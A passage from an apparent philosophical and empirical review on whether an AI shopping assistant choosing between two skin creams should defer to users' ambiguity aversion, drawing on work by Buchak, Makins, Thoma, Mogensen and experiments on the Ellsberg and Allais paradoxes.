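Neither position applies to ambiguity without an extra step. Both are about avoiding bad outcomes, and the two creams have the same possible outcomes, so even a very cautious decision-maker who accepted the 55 percent figure would order the newer one. Thinking about the user's possible future selves doesn't change this. Buchak has suggested that a risky choice for one person resembles dividing goods among the people they might become, and Buchak (2026) argues in a conference talk that taking risks for a person is tightly connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people. But the worst-off future self has an itchy rash whichever cream the assistant orders.

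Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats ambiguity aversion as a kind of risk aversion. On this view, people dislike a wide spread in the chances they might be facing, as well as in the outcomes. He compares a coin known to be fair with a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. Someone can be equally confident of heads with both coins and still pay more for a bet on the fair one. If that is a reasonable form of caution, Buchak's default extends to it, and an assistant with no information about its user should avoid unknown odds.

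This default would often give users the wrong cream. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, uses a rule that gives weight $\alpha$ to an option's highest expected utility over the plausible probabilities and $1-\alpha$ to its lowest. A person with $\alpha$ below 0.5 is ambiguity averse. The newer cream is then worth

$$0.75\alpha + 0.35(1-\alpha)$$

which is more than the older cream's 0.49 whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.35. So a user with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 dislikes ambiguity and would still want the newer cream, but an assistant that assumed the most averse reasonable attitude would probably order the older one. It would do better to ask.

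A rule to be cautious when choosing for others may not settle what to choose, because aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can favour different options. Buchak compares two charitable programmes that do equal good on average. One reliably does a small amount of good. The other lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about one percentage point, though nobody knows exactly how much. A risk-averse donor prefers the second because it makes the worst outcome less likely, while an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the first because its effect is known. A donor with both attitudes has to work out which is stronger.

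### Attitudes that patients don't endorse

Makins (2023) gives the fullest argument for deference in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*. He imagines a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling one. A treatment cures the disabling condition but has unpleasant side effects for everyone. Giving it is safer, while withholding it could turn out either better or much worse.

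Doctors defer to patients about how bad a disease or a treatment's side effects would be. Makins thinks the two usual reasons for this also support deferring to patients' attitudes to risk. The first is autonomy. A doctor who can't let the patient decide can still respect them by trying to make the choice they would have made, which depends partly on their attitude to risk. The second is beneficence, the duty to do what is good for the patient. Whether a person's good consists in getting what they prefer or their preferences are good evidence of what is good for them, the doctor should take account of the risks the patient would prefer to run.

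Makins then limits the principle, because some patients always play safe and wish they didn't, and others habitually gamble and would like to be more careful. He thinks doctors should follow the attitude that the patient would endorse on reflection rather than the habit.

*On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes* (Debrabander, 2023) is a reply to Makins, who had presented deference as practical as well as ethical because doctors can reliably find out what risks their patients are willing to take. Debrabander points out that a patient who systematically takes more risks than they think they should is a problem for that proposal. The difficulty, as the title suggests, is that a doctor can observe how a patient chooses but will find it much harder to learn which attitude the patient would endorse. Many people have never considered whether they like their own caution, and someone might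 endorse it while wishing they didn't. Counting only considered attitudes could also make doctors more paternalistic, since it gives them grounds to set aside any preference that a patient hasn't examined.

This all applies to ambiguity, and an assistant that relies on purchase records is in a worse position than a doctor, because the records show that the user avoids untested products but not whether the user is content to be like that. The user who heard the whole case for the newer cream and still asked for the older one has come fairly close to endorsing the aversion, but most users will never have that conversation.

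People have a right to make healthcare choices for themselves that others think irrational, but Makins doesn't claim that doctors must make irrational choices *for* them. Critics of ambiguity aversion such as Al-Najjar and Weinstein could therefore accept his whole argument and deny that it covers Ellsberg choices, which they consider irrational.

### Ends, means and beliefs

Thoma thinks the answer depends on whether an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing what one wants, as Buchak understands it, or a concern for the chances themselves. Suppose a proxy picks the second treatment for a patient who would have picked the first, and the patient is lucky and loses no years. If the patient's caution was only a way of pursuing a long life, they got everything they wanted. But if they cared about the chances themselves, the proxy took away something they valued, even though things turned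 out well.

The same test applies to the creams. Say the assistant orders the newer cream against the user's inclination, and the rash clears up. A user who values chances in the way Bradley describes might still have lost something, but one who cares only about the rash hasn't.

The case for deference is weaker if the aversion is only a means to an end. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left one of two identical lettuces. A friend who shops for them and takes the right one doesn't wrong them. Attitudes to risk may matter more, because they can be part of a person's character. Even so, a cautious person may be happy for someone bolder to act for them, and people sometimes hire agents for this reason.

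Aversion to ambiguity might be partly a belief, a possibility Thoma sets aside by assuming that patient and decision-maker agree on the probabilities. Doctors defer to patients about how much a side effect would bother them, but not about how often a drug works. Stefánsson draws a similar line in his own setting, where he counts ambiguity aversion but ignores people's mistaken beliefs about how their interests are best served. That line is easy to draw with two coins, where everybody agrees on the facts, but harder with a cream, where they may not.

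Suppose a new study estimates that the newer cream works for 55 percent of people, with a standard error of three percentage points. The user and the assistant both read it and apply the maxmin rule. The assistant disregards success rates outside the 90 percent confidence interval, which runs from about 50 to 60 percent. The user wants to be surer and uses the 99 percent interval, which runs from about 47 to 63 percent. The older cream works for 49 percent of people, which is between the two lower bounds, so the assistant would choose the newer cream and the user would choose the older one.

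The two have the same evidence, and neither has misread it. They seem to disagree about which success rates are plausible because they differ in how sure they want to be before they dismiss a possibility, and reading the study more closely would not settle that. So the assistant should probably treat the wider range as part of the user's attitude and defer to it. If the user insisted that the success rate could easily be 35 percent, nearly seven standard errors below the estimate, that would be a mistake about the evidence, and the assistant should correct it, as a doctor would. Many real cases will fall in between.

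The mixture of attitude and belief also weakens one of Makins's two reasons for deference more than the other. Patients are good judges of what pain is like for them, so their preferences are good evidence of what pain relief is worth. They have no similar insight into how to act on thin evidence, and an assistant that has read all the studies may well be better at it. The argument from autonomy is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the user being a good judge. The case for deference under ambiguity therefore rests mainly on the rash being the user's own, which is a strong reason when the user bears the whole result but a much weaker one when other people share it.

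### One user or all of them

Developers choose for many users at once. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whom an artificial agent stands in for, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might be a proxy for its user, or for the designers and regulators who can control the behavior of many such agents.

In one of her examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once might reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But if a developer has to settle a hundred independent choices like this at once, caution looks unreasonable. The cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving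 fewer than 100.

A self-driving car raises the same problem. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

So an agent that stands in for a user should sometimes be risk-averse, while one that stands in for a developer should be risk-neutral. Thoma sees serious problems either way. Developers who follow their users' caution knowingly choose a design that will almost certainly do worse overall. If they don't follow it, they impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people differ and used to decide for themselves. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases.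 She notes that designers usually build such agents to maximise the expected value of some objective, and rarely acknowledge that this already favours the developer's perspective.

The large numbers don't change the odds for any single user. A risk-averse user therefore has no new reason to accept the risky option, and Thoma says such a user wouldn't endorse it.

Looking only at totals can mean ignoring a preference that everyone shares. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) describes two lotteries for two people. Whichever ticket comes up, both lotteries produce the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. Yet both people, given their attitudes to risk, prefer the same lottery. Someone who cared only about outcomes would have no reason to choose it for them. Mogensen concludes that the reason to respect people's attitudes to risk is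 the need to justify a choice to each person, not the aim of producing the best outcome.

His example uses known odds, but the three-colour urn gives a version with ambiguity. Suppose a developer must hand out tickets on one draw to two ambiguity-averse users, Ana and Ben, in one of two ways:

| Ball drawn | Ana holds red, Ben holds black-or-yellow | Ana holds black, Ben holds red-or-yellow |
|---|---|---|
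| Red | Ana wins | Ben wins |
| Black | Ben wins | Ana wins |
| Yellow | Ben wins | Ben wins |

Exactly one of Ana and Ben wins under either arrangement, so a developer who only counts winners is indifferent. Ana and Ben both prefer the first because it gives each of them known odds. A developer who chose the second would have no good reason to give either of them.

### When every user faces the same unknown

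The rescue centre and the car both involve precise probabilities and independent cases. A new product may offer neither. To see how much of Thoma's argument survives, take another invented case, in which 10,000 users each have a bet on the unknown urn of 100 green and yellow balls described earlier. Each user gets a separate draw, and the ball goes back afterwards. The developer can have every assistant bet on green, have half of them bet on each colour, or have them all take a known 49 percent chance instead. The expected number of winners is:

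| What the urn holds | All on green | Half on each colour | Known 49 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 green balls | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| 50 green balls | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| 80 green balls | 8,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 |

If every assistant bets on green, adding users brings the share of winners closer to the share of green balls. Nobody knows that share, so adding users doesn't reduce the ambiguity. If half the assistants bet on each colour, the expected win rate is 50 percent whatever the urn holds, by the same cancellation as in the Raiffa hedge. The number of winners will almost always be within about 100 of 5,000. Even a developer who used the maxmin rule should prefer this split to the known 49 percent.

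Buchak reaches a similar result for charity. A donor has $200 to give to two charities, each of which does either one or two units of good per $100. The first charity has either a 25 or a 75 percent chance of doing two units, and the two charities' chances add up to 100 percent. Giving everything to one charity then has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5 units, and the donor doesn't know which. Splitting the money equally has an expected value of exactly 3. The chances could be linked in this way if the charities fund research based on opposing theories of a disease. When they aren't, splitting doesn't reduce the overall ambiguity.

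The choice also depends on what other donors do. If most people already give to the first charity, an ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the overall result should give the whole $200 to the second. A developer, like all the donors together, can set the overall split directly, but a single user's assistant can't.

The two creams' success rates don't constrain each other. If all 10,000 users had the rash and used the newer cream, between 3,500 and 7,500 of them would recover. If half used each cream, between 4,200 and 6,200 would recover. If they all used the older one, about 4,900 would recover. The developer of the rescue centre could be confident because good and bad luck would even out over many independent cases. The users of the newer cream all depend on the same unknown success rate, so the uncertainty about that rate doesn't even out across them.

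A developer does have one advantage here, because it can learn from its users. Some users won't mind unknown odds and will want the newer cream. If 400 of them report how it went, and they are reasonably typical, the developer can estimate the success rate to within about five percentage points. Deferring to these users would therefore also help more cautious ones, who could then choose with far better information.

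In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis about regulating medical AI, Zhou (2026) would defer to patients' attitudes to risk whenever they are known. Zhou considers the number of people or the frequency of the choice only when those attitudes are unknown, and would then require policymakers to maximise expected utility for frequent choices. That order of priority seems right for the creams too. But repeating a choice doesn't provide the probability needed to calculate expected utility, and it doesn't make the result safe when every case depends on the same unknown.

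Whether an individual user could accept the developer's split depends on how the developer assigns the colours. Suppose users with odd account numbers get green and the others get yellow. About half of all users will win, so the developer faces known odds, but a user with an odd number still has an unknown chance of winning. If the developer instead assigns each user a colour by a fair random draw, every user starts with a known 50 percent chance. An ambiguity-averse user can accept that over the known 49 percent, provided they accept the reasoning behind the hedge and don't ask to switch once they see their colour. Ambiguity is easier to deal with than risk in this respect, because no way of assigning rescue teams would give a cautious coordinator a certain rescue at the second accident.

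With the creams, a random draw doesn't remove the ambiguity, so a maxmin user would still want the older cream. A developer who sent this user the newer cream could justify it only by saying that the best estimate favours it, a reason the user has already heard and rejected.

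## Whether people stand by it after reflection

Ellsberg's evidence that careful people keep their choices after hearing the argument against them came from conversations with colleagues. Researchers have since put such arguments to hundreds of other people, mostly students, and recorded what they chose afterwards. Most of these experiments tested Savage's axioms, or similar ones, with known odds, and only a few used unknown odds. The results with known odds are relevant to ambiguity aversion only if people feel the same way about an axiom whether or not the odds are known.

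### Explaining the urn

Kuzmics and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the two urns from their version of Raiffa's argument. A bet on white, from the known urn, wins 49 percent of the time. A bet on green or on yellow, from the unknown urn, has odds the players don't know. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each made one bet for $10, some after watching short videos. One video gave the case for choosing between green and yellow by coin toss, which wins half the time whichever colour is drawn. Another, in closely matching language, gave the case against, which is that the player holds a bet at unknown odds whichever way the coin lands. Neither video recommended a bet.

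In some sessions, students could choose the coin toss as a fourth option, and a fellow student would toss the coin. In the others, they could only imagine a coin. Different students took part in each version, so the table compares groups and doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin on offer | Chose white, coin on offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
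| Case for the coin only | 27% | 29% |
| Case against the coin only | not tested | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

When no coin is offered, white is an Ellsberg choice, and the maxmin rule permits it. When a coin is offered, a player following that rule should take it. White stayed popular without the coin and lost support when the coin was available, as we would expect if students disliked unknown odds and the videos helped them see what they were choosing.

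The evidence is thin, though. The rise from 45 to 58 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.142). With about 60 students in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 31-point rise. The fall from 37 to 23 percent was borderline (p = 0.057). The contrast between the two conditions looks firmer. After both videos, 58 percent chose white without a coin and 23 percent chose it with one (p < 0.001), while the gap among students who saw no video could easily have been chance (p = 0.402). But Kuzmics and colleagues disclose that they added this comparison after seeing the data, so its p-value is weaker evidence than it appears.

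Still, nothing here suggests that a balanced explanation removes the aversion when the odds stay unknown. Kuzmics and colleagues roughly divide their students into three groups. At least 23 percent chose in a way that no model of ambiguity aversion they considered allows, up to 35 percent were averse in a way that such models do allow, and the rest fitted subjective expected utility. They got the 35 by subtracting 23 from 58, which assumes that confusion was equally common with and without the coin. But students without the coin may have been more confused. In a questionnaire afterwards, 17 percent of them said the videos had made their preference less clear, against 3 percent of those with the coin, and confused students may well choose the bet with the stated odds.

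Hearing only one side affected what students chose, which should concern anyone who designs an assistant. Among students without a coin, 27 percent chose white after hearing only Raiffa's case for tossing one, compared with 58 percent after hearing both cases. Both groups had the same facts about the urns. An assistant that gave users only Raiffa's case could easily conclude that most of them had seen their mistake.

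### Teaching people the paradox

Jia, Furlong and colleagues (2020), in *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*, taught people that their caution was costing them money. They analysed the choices of 119 people from Yale and the surrounding city. In half of the trials, people chose between a 50 percent chance of $5 and a draw, paying up to $65, from a partly covered bag of red and blue chips. The visible chips might show that the chance of red was between 25 and 75 percent. In the other half, the bag was uncovered, so the odds were known.

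Red was the winning colour in half of the trials with each bag, and blue in the other half. At the end, one randomly chosen trial paid out. This amounted to a Raiffa hedge, because someone who always chose a given covered bag had a 50 percent chance of winning regardless of its contents. The best policy was therefore to take the covered bag whenever it paid more than $5. At first, people did this 70 percent of the time. One group then worked through the calculation of that 50 percent chance, a second group watched it, and a third learned about an unrelated reasoning error. Afterwards, the first group took the better-paying bag 85 percent of the time and the second 82 percent, while the third hardly changed.

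Jia and colleagues also compared each person's choices with what that person would probably have chosen if the bag's odds were known to be 50 percent. The shortfall due to ambiguity fell from 23 to 9 percentage points for those who did the calculation and from 22 to 12 for those who watched, but rose from 22 to 27 for the third group. Relative to that group, the two lessons shifted people by about 1.0 and 0.85 standard deviations, large effects for this kind of experiment. Teaching removed roughly half of the aversion, and doing the calculation did not reduce it significantly more than watching.

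Whether the lesson convinced people is less clear. If the reasoning had changed their choices, those who could explain the paradox better afterwards should have changed more, but they didn't. Jia and colleagues could not rule out that some people simply adopted the recommended strategy, since the lesson implied that their earlier choices had been poor. The lesson also made people somewhat bolder with *known* odds. They chose the riskier lottery about 6 percentage points more often, though nothing they had learned applied to those choices. An assistant that explains ambiguity to a user might likewise change how the user handles ordinary risk, without anyone having asked it to.

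The lesson was correct only because the payment scheme contained a hedge. Once people learned that the ambiguity cancelled out, many stopped avoiding it, much as the students in Santa Barbara did when they had a coin. The ambiguity doesn't cancel out in the choice between the two creams. The closest evidence for that choice comes from the condition without a coin, where white was less popular among students who had heard only the argument for tossing a coin, but not among those who had heard both arguments.

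That doesn't mean everyone who holds out has a considered preference. Kuzmics and colleagues describe an experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus in which avoiding the unknown urn is plainly a mistake. A player chooses an urn and wins if two separate draws from it give the same colour. An urn with equal numbers of two colours gives a 50 percent chance. If one colour makes up a share $p$ of the unknown urn, the chance there is

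$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

which is never less than one half. With 70 balls of one colour and 30 of the other, it is 58 percent. Many people choose the known urn anyway. Jabarian and Lazarus gave some of them extra problems that brought out the reason, and people seemed to understand it, but they went back to the original problem and still chose the known urn. People can apparently follow an explanation and fail to apply it, so a user who keeps a choice after hearing one hasn't necessarily judged it and found it wanting.

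Talking with other people may do more to reduce ambiguity aversion. Kuzmics and colleagues cite several experiments on groups and on people whose peers were watching, and most found choices closer to ambiguity-neutral. It is hard to say whether this is because other people supply better arguments or because people don't want to look timid.

### The same axiom with known odds

All the other experiments on axioms described here used known odds, with one partial exception. They tested risk, but some of them tested the sure-thing principle itself. The gambles that Allais put to Savage show how people can break that principle without any ambiguity. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the gambles pay as follows:

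| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Tickets 12 to 100 correspond to the yellow balls in the urn. They pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4. Without them, the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between Gambles 3 and 4.

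The partial exception is a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who gave people written arguments about Allais's kind of problem (risk) and Ellsberg's kind (ambiguity). *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts the Allais part. Of 29 participants, 59 percent broke the sure-thing principle. They then read an argument for the principle by a fictional Dr S, and the others read an argument against it by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their first answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive. But the choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few to show which doctor had the better case.

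Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the Allais test, again under risk, with real payments and 147 people. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, regard the result as validating the original. Sixty people broke the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did afterwards, but many had switched. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the original 60 to obey it, and Allais's argument persuaded 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it to break it. If changing your mind after an argument shows that your first choice was a mistake, then a large share of the people who first agreed with Savage were mistaken too.

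### Choosing a rule in advance

A different method avoids having an expert tell people they are wrong. In an experiment that dealt only with risk, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 students which rules they wanted their choices to follow. If a student selected a rule, it would make a later choice for them, for real money. Otherwise, they would make that choice themselves. The students then chose among lotteries picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Students who had broken a rule they had selected saw the rule and their choices side by side, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

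The rules were six standard axioms, each paired with an opposite. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. On average, about 85 percent of students selected a standard axiom and about 10 percent selected an opposite, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them. Selecting an axiom didn't make them any better at following it. When they saw where their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that the students regarded the choices they changed as mistakes.

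The average covers very different axioms, two of which are closely related to the sure-thing principle. Branch independence means that if two lotteries share a prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another in both shouldn't change which lottery a person prefers. Savage's answers violated this axiom. Students corrected 55 percent of their violations of it and never dropped it, but there were only 22 violations. The independence axiom means that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery. Students corrected 34 percent of their 96 violations of this axiom, dropped the axiom in 16 percent and left 47 percent unchanged.

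Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which focused on independence and its opposite. The results fit poorly with the view that violations are mistakes. People changed 31 percent of their violations of independence to fit it, and the same share of their violations of the opposite rule to fit that rule. People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with independence than to drop it, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

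Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. Students corrected violations of the standard axiom more readily than violations of its opposite only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks tea from tea, coffee and juice should also pick tea from tea and coffee. Neither branch independence nor independence showed a reliable difference. This evidence is limited because few students had selected the opposite axioms. The data on the opposite of branch independence, for example, contain only eight violations.

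Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, again under risk, that tested only one axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people corrected 21 percent of their violations of the axiom and 7 percent of their violations of the opposite rule. This confirms the original pattern for this axiom, though the effect was much smaller. But 51 percent of these people had also selected the opposite rule, which suggests many of them gave the rules little thought.

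### The choice assistant

Herweg and colleagues changed the method in ways that reversed its main result. Their study, at the University of Bonn, also covered only risk and had 237 people in its main analysis. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" that could choose on a person's behalf, left out the nonsensical opposites, and let everyone revisit all their decisions, whether or not these conflicted. People also saw all their choices about an axiom together, instead of one conflict at a time.

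In Bonn, where people saw no silly rules for comparison, the sensible ones were less popular. About 83 percent wanted the assistant that always avoided a lottery that was worse across the board (the axiom of stochastic dominance). Only 40 percent wanted the one that applied branch independence, which is the known-odds version of the principle that Ellsberg choices break. Among Nielsen and Rehbeck's students, 82 percent had selected branch independence. Some of the people in Bonn who declined that assistant may have accepted the principle but preferred to choose for themselves.

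Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting to follow the axiom and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting to follow the axiom and still broke it. By this standard, about 70 percent of the clear-cut violations were intentional. If each person's behaviour on each axiom counts as one case, 25 percent of cases were clear-cut violations, 59 percent involved no violation, and 16 percent were too mixed to classify.

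Part of the disagreement comes from how each classification treats people who do nothing. If someone turns down an axiom, breaks it, and then clicks through the last stage without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues count that person as an intentional violator. Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked such people to reconsider, because they followed up on a violation only if the person had selected the axiom. To check how much this matters, Herweg and colleagues dropped everyone who had turned an axiom down at the start. The table gives the intentional share of the clear-cut violations.

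| Axiom | Everyone | Only those who had first selected the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

(Consistency here means treating two lotteries alike if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities.)

The intentional share falls by roughly 30 percentage points for every axiom. Which column to use depends on the question. The right-hand column shows how often someone who accepts an axiom breaks it by accident. An assistant with a new user doesn't know whether the user accepts the axiom, so the left-hand column is the better guide for it. But that column probably overstates how deliberate people are, because people have to make some effort to correct a mistake and none to be counted as intentional violators. The person had changed their mind about the axiom itself in only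 29 percent of the intentional cases. Those people had wanted to follow the axiom, seen what it required and given it up, which is about as clear a rejection as an experiment can show. The rest may have rejected it from the beginning, or may have been tired after an hour of lotteries.

How the lotteries were displayed mattered less. Herweg and colleagues had lined up the prizes so that people could see what they might regret, which gives a reason to break the axioms. They then repeated the experiment with 112 more people and the plainer layout that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. Violations of stochastic dominance disappeared, but most of the clear-cut violations of the other three axioms were still intentional, including 87 percent of those involving branch independence.

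Arguments for breaking a rule probably matter more. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed students a rule and their own choices that broke it, but nobody told them why a sensible person might break it. Humphrey and Kruse gave people who had obeyed the sure-thing principle an argument for breaking it, and more than a third of them then did. When the students in Santa Barbara had no coin to toss, they also chose white far more often after hearing both sides than after hearing only the case for tossing one. These experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that people shown only the case for consistency tend to move towards it, and that hearing the opposing case can reverse this for many of them.

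People may also stand by a choice that violates an axiom because the violation is hard to see. Bayle and colleagues suggest that this is why people correct violations of simple axioms but leave violations of axioms about mixed lotteries. They also suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it. An assistant should respect the preference of a user who rejects an axiom, but a user who can't follow the axiom might want help. The revision rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation applies. Ellsberg's urns are at least as hard to think about as most of these lotteries, so it is also unclear whether people who keep an Ellsberg choice reject the axiom or can't follow it.

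### Whether a changed mind uncovers a preference

Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage's own change of mind, perhaps the most famous in decision theory, gives no support to the assumption that people have consistent *latent* preferences and that errors distort their choices. Much of the economics behind "nudges" relies on something like this assumption. On that view, an analyst can recover what people really want by removing the errors. If the user with the rash hears the explanation and asks for the newer cream, the analyst would conclude that the user had wanted it all along but was confused.

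They find no error in Savage's first answer. He knew the prizes and the odds, made no slip in his reasoning, and didn't give in to a temptation he disapproved of. Allais had described Gamble 3 as an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 as a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, which makes Gamble 4 look much better. Savage then laid the gambles out as numbered tickets and set aside tickets 12 to 100. That left a sure $500,000 against ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, and he preferred the sure money. His preference thus changed with the description. He sided with the ticket version because he approved of that way of looking at the problem, but he admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answer.

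Savage explained what he meant by an error with a story about a car. A man buying one for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car, and he realises his mistake. But Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never explains why the second comparison is the correct one. The man may be careless with large sums or too stingy with small ones.

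Another person could follow every step of Savage's reasoning and arrive at the same two conflicting preferences. That person would have to give up one of them, but might keep the original, or give it up and then return to it on seeing the gambles described in the old way again. Savage resolved the conflict through his preference for the ticket version, which other people may not share.

The same gap appears with ambiguity. Suppose a user chooses the older cream for a rash but would also rather bet on the older cream failing than on the newer one failing. No single probability that the newer cream works can justify both choices. The user could remove the conflict by ordering the newer cream, or by keeping the older cream and betting on the newer one to fail, which would mean deciding that the newer cream works less than 49 percent of the time. Either change satisfies Savage's axioms. The user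 will probably switch creams if the assistant emphasizes the best estimate of 55 percent, but may switch bets if it emphasizes the conflicting studies.

The new choice still has value. The user has thought about the decision and may ask for whichever cream they like, and Gilboa's test requires only that people want to change after seeing the analysis, even if they had no wish to before. The objection applies when an assistant generalises from the users it has talked to. If most of them switch to the newer cream and the assistant then quietly orders it for everyone else, it is assuming that the others have a preference that the conversation may have created.

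A preference that people already had should at least survive a change of wording. The paid experiments described here each ended within a single session, so they can't show whether people still held their revised views a week later. An assistant is better placed to find out, because it could describe the two creams in different words when the user next needs a tube and see which one the user asks for.

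## Whether ambiguity aversion is a stable trait

An assistant that learns a user's attitude to unknown odds in November and acts on it in May assumes the attitude hasn't changed. A few well-chosen questions could guide many later purchases if the attitude lasts, but if it comes and goes, the assistant would have to ask each time because old purchases would be a poor guide to it.

A stable attitude could still be a mistake. People can mispronounce a word for forty years and be grateful when corrected. If ambiguity aversion came from trouble with probabilities, it would last as long as the trouble did. So evidence that the aversion is stable helps an assistant judge how long it can rely on what it has learned, but helps much less in judging whether the user would endorse the aversion.

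### Measuring it with two numbers

Most of the urn experiments sort people into averse, neutral or seeking, which is too coarse to track one person over time. The economist Aurélien Baillon and colleagues devised a finer measure that also works for events outside the laboratory, such as a rise in share prices. It uses matching probabilities. An event's matching probability is the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds as good as a bet that pays the same prize if the event happens.

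The researcher first divides the future into three events, exactly one of which will happen. Over the next six months, for instance, a stock index might gain more than 10 percent, lose more than 5 percent, or do something in between. The researcher then measures the person's matching probability for each event and for each pair of events, such as "a large gain or a large loss". Let $s$ be the average for the single events and $c$ the average for the pairs. The two indices are

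$$\text{aversion} = 1 - c - s$$

$$\text{insensitivity} = 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - (c - s)\right)$$

A person who treats unknown odds like known ones scores zero on both. Their matching probabilities equal their own probability estimates, so the matching probabilities for the three single events add up to 1 and average 1/3. Each event belongs to two pairs, so the matching probabilities for the three pairs add up to 2 and average 2/3. These averages are the same whether the person expects a boom or a crash, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the person believes.

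Someone with $s = 0.30$ and $c = 0.55$ has an aversion index of $1 - 0.55 - 0.30 = 0.15$. Their insensitivity index is $3 \times (1/3 - 0.25) = 0.25$, because adding a second event to a bet raises its value by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for a neutral person.

A common simplification is that matching probabilities lie on a straight line, except for events the person considers impossible or certain. This person's line is $m = 0.05 + 0.75p$, where $p$ is their own probability for the event:

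| Own probability | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 72.5% |

This user avoids ambiguity when an event is likely and seeks it when the event is unlikely. Suppose the rash is a stubborn kind that the older cream clears up for 11 percent of people, while the best estimate for the newer cream is 10 percent. The user would consider the newer cream as good as a known 12.5 percent chance of success and would want it. An assistant that had learned only the aversion index might subtract the shortfall at even odds, 7.5 points, from every estimate. It would then value the newer cream at 2.5 percent and order the older one.

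Economists interpret the insensitivity index in two ways. It may show that a person responds too little to differences in likelihood. In some models that use a set of probabilities, it instead measures how much ambiguity the person perceives, and better information ought to change that perception.

### Six rounds with the same people

The largest study of stability, *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025), measured the attitudes of 2,177 people from a representative Dutch panel in up to six rounds between November 2018 and May 2021. Participants chose between lotteries with known odds and bets on the Amsterdam stock index, for a prize of €20.

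The averages give an aversion index of about 0.07 and an insensitivity index of about 0.78. Some of that insensitivity is carelessness. In a typical round, 55 percent of people valued some event more highly than a broader event that included it, which no theory of ambiguity allows. Slips like this inflate the insensitivity index, so von Gaudecker and colleagues fitted a model that also estimates how much each person's answers vary at random. The median insensitivity was then about 0.6 and the median aversion about 0.06. (They report half the aversion index. The figures here are for the full index.)

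In this model, the median person chooses between betting on an event and betting on a lottery with the same odds as their own estimate of the event. They bet on the event 95 percent of the time when those odds are 25 percent, 36 percent of the time when they are 50 percent, and 1 percent of the time when they are 75 percent. This person is mildly ambiguity averse on average, but that description would be wrong about most of their choices.

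People also differ a lot. The researchers sorted them into four groups, and the last three columns show how often an average member of each group would bet on the event at those odds.

| Group | Share of people | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 70% | 50% | 31% |
| Averse | 27% | 58% | 15% | 1% |
| Seeking | 23% | 93% | 64% | 24% |
| Very noisy | 20% | 60% | 45% | 30% |

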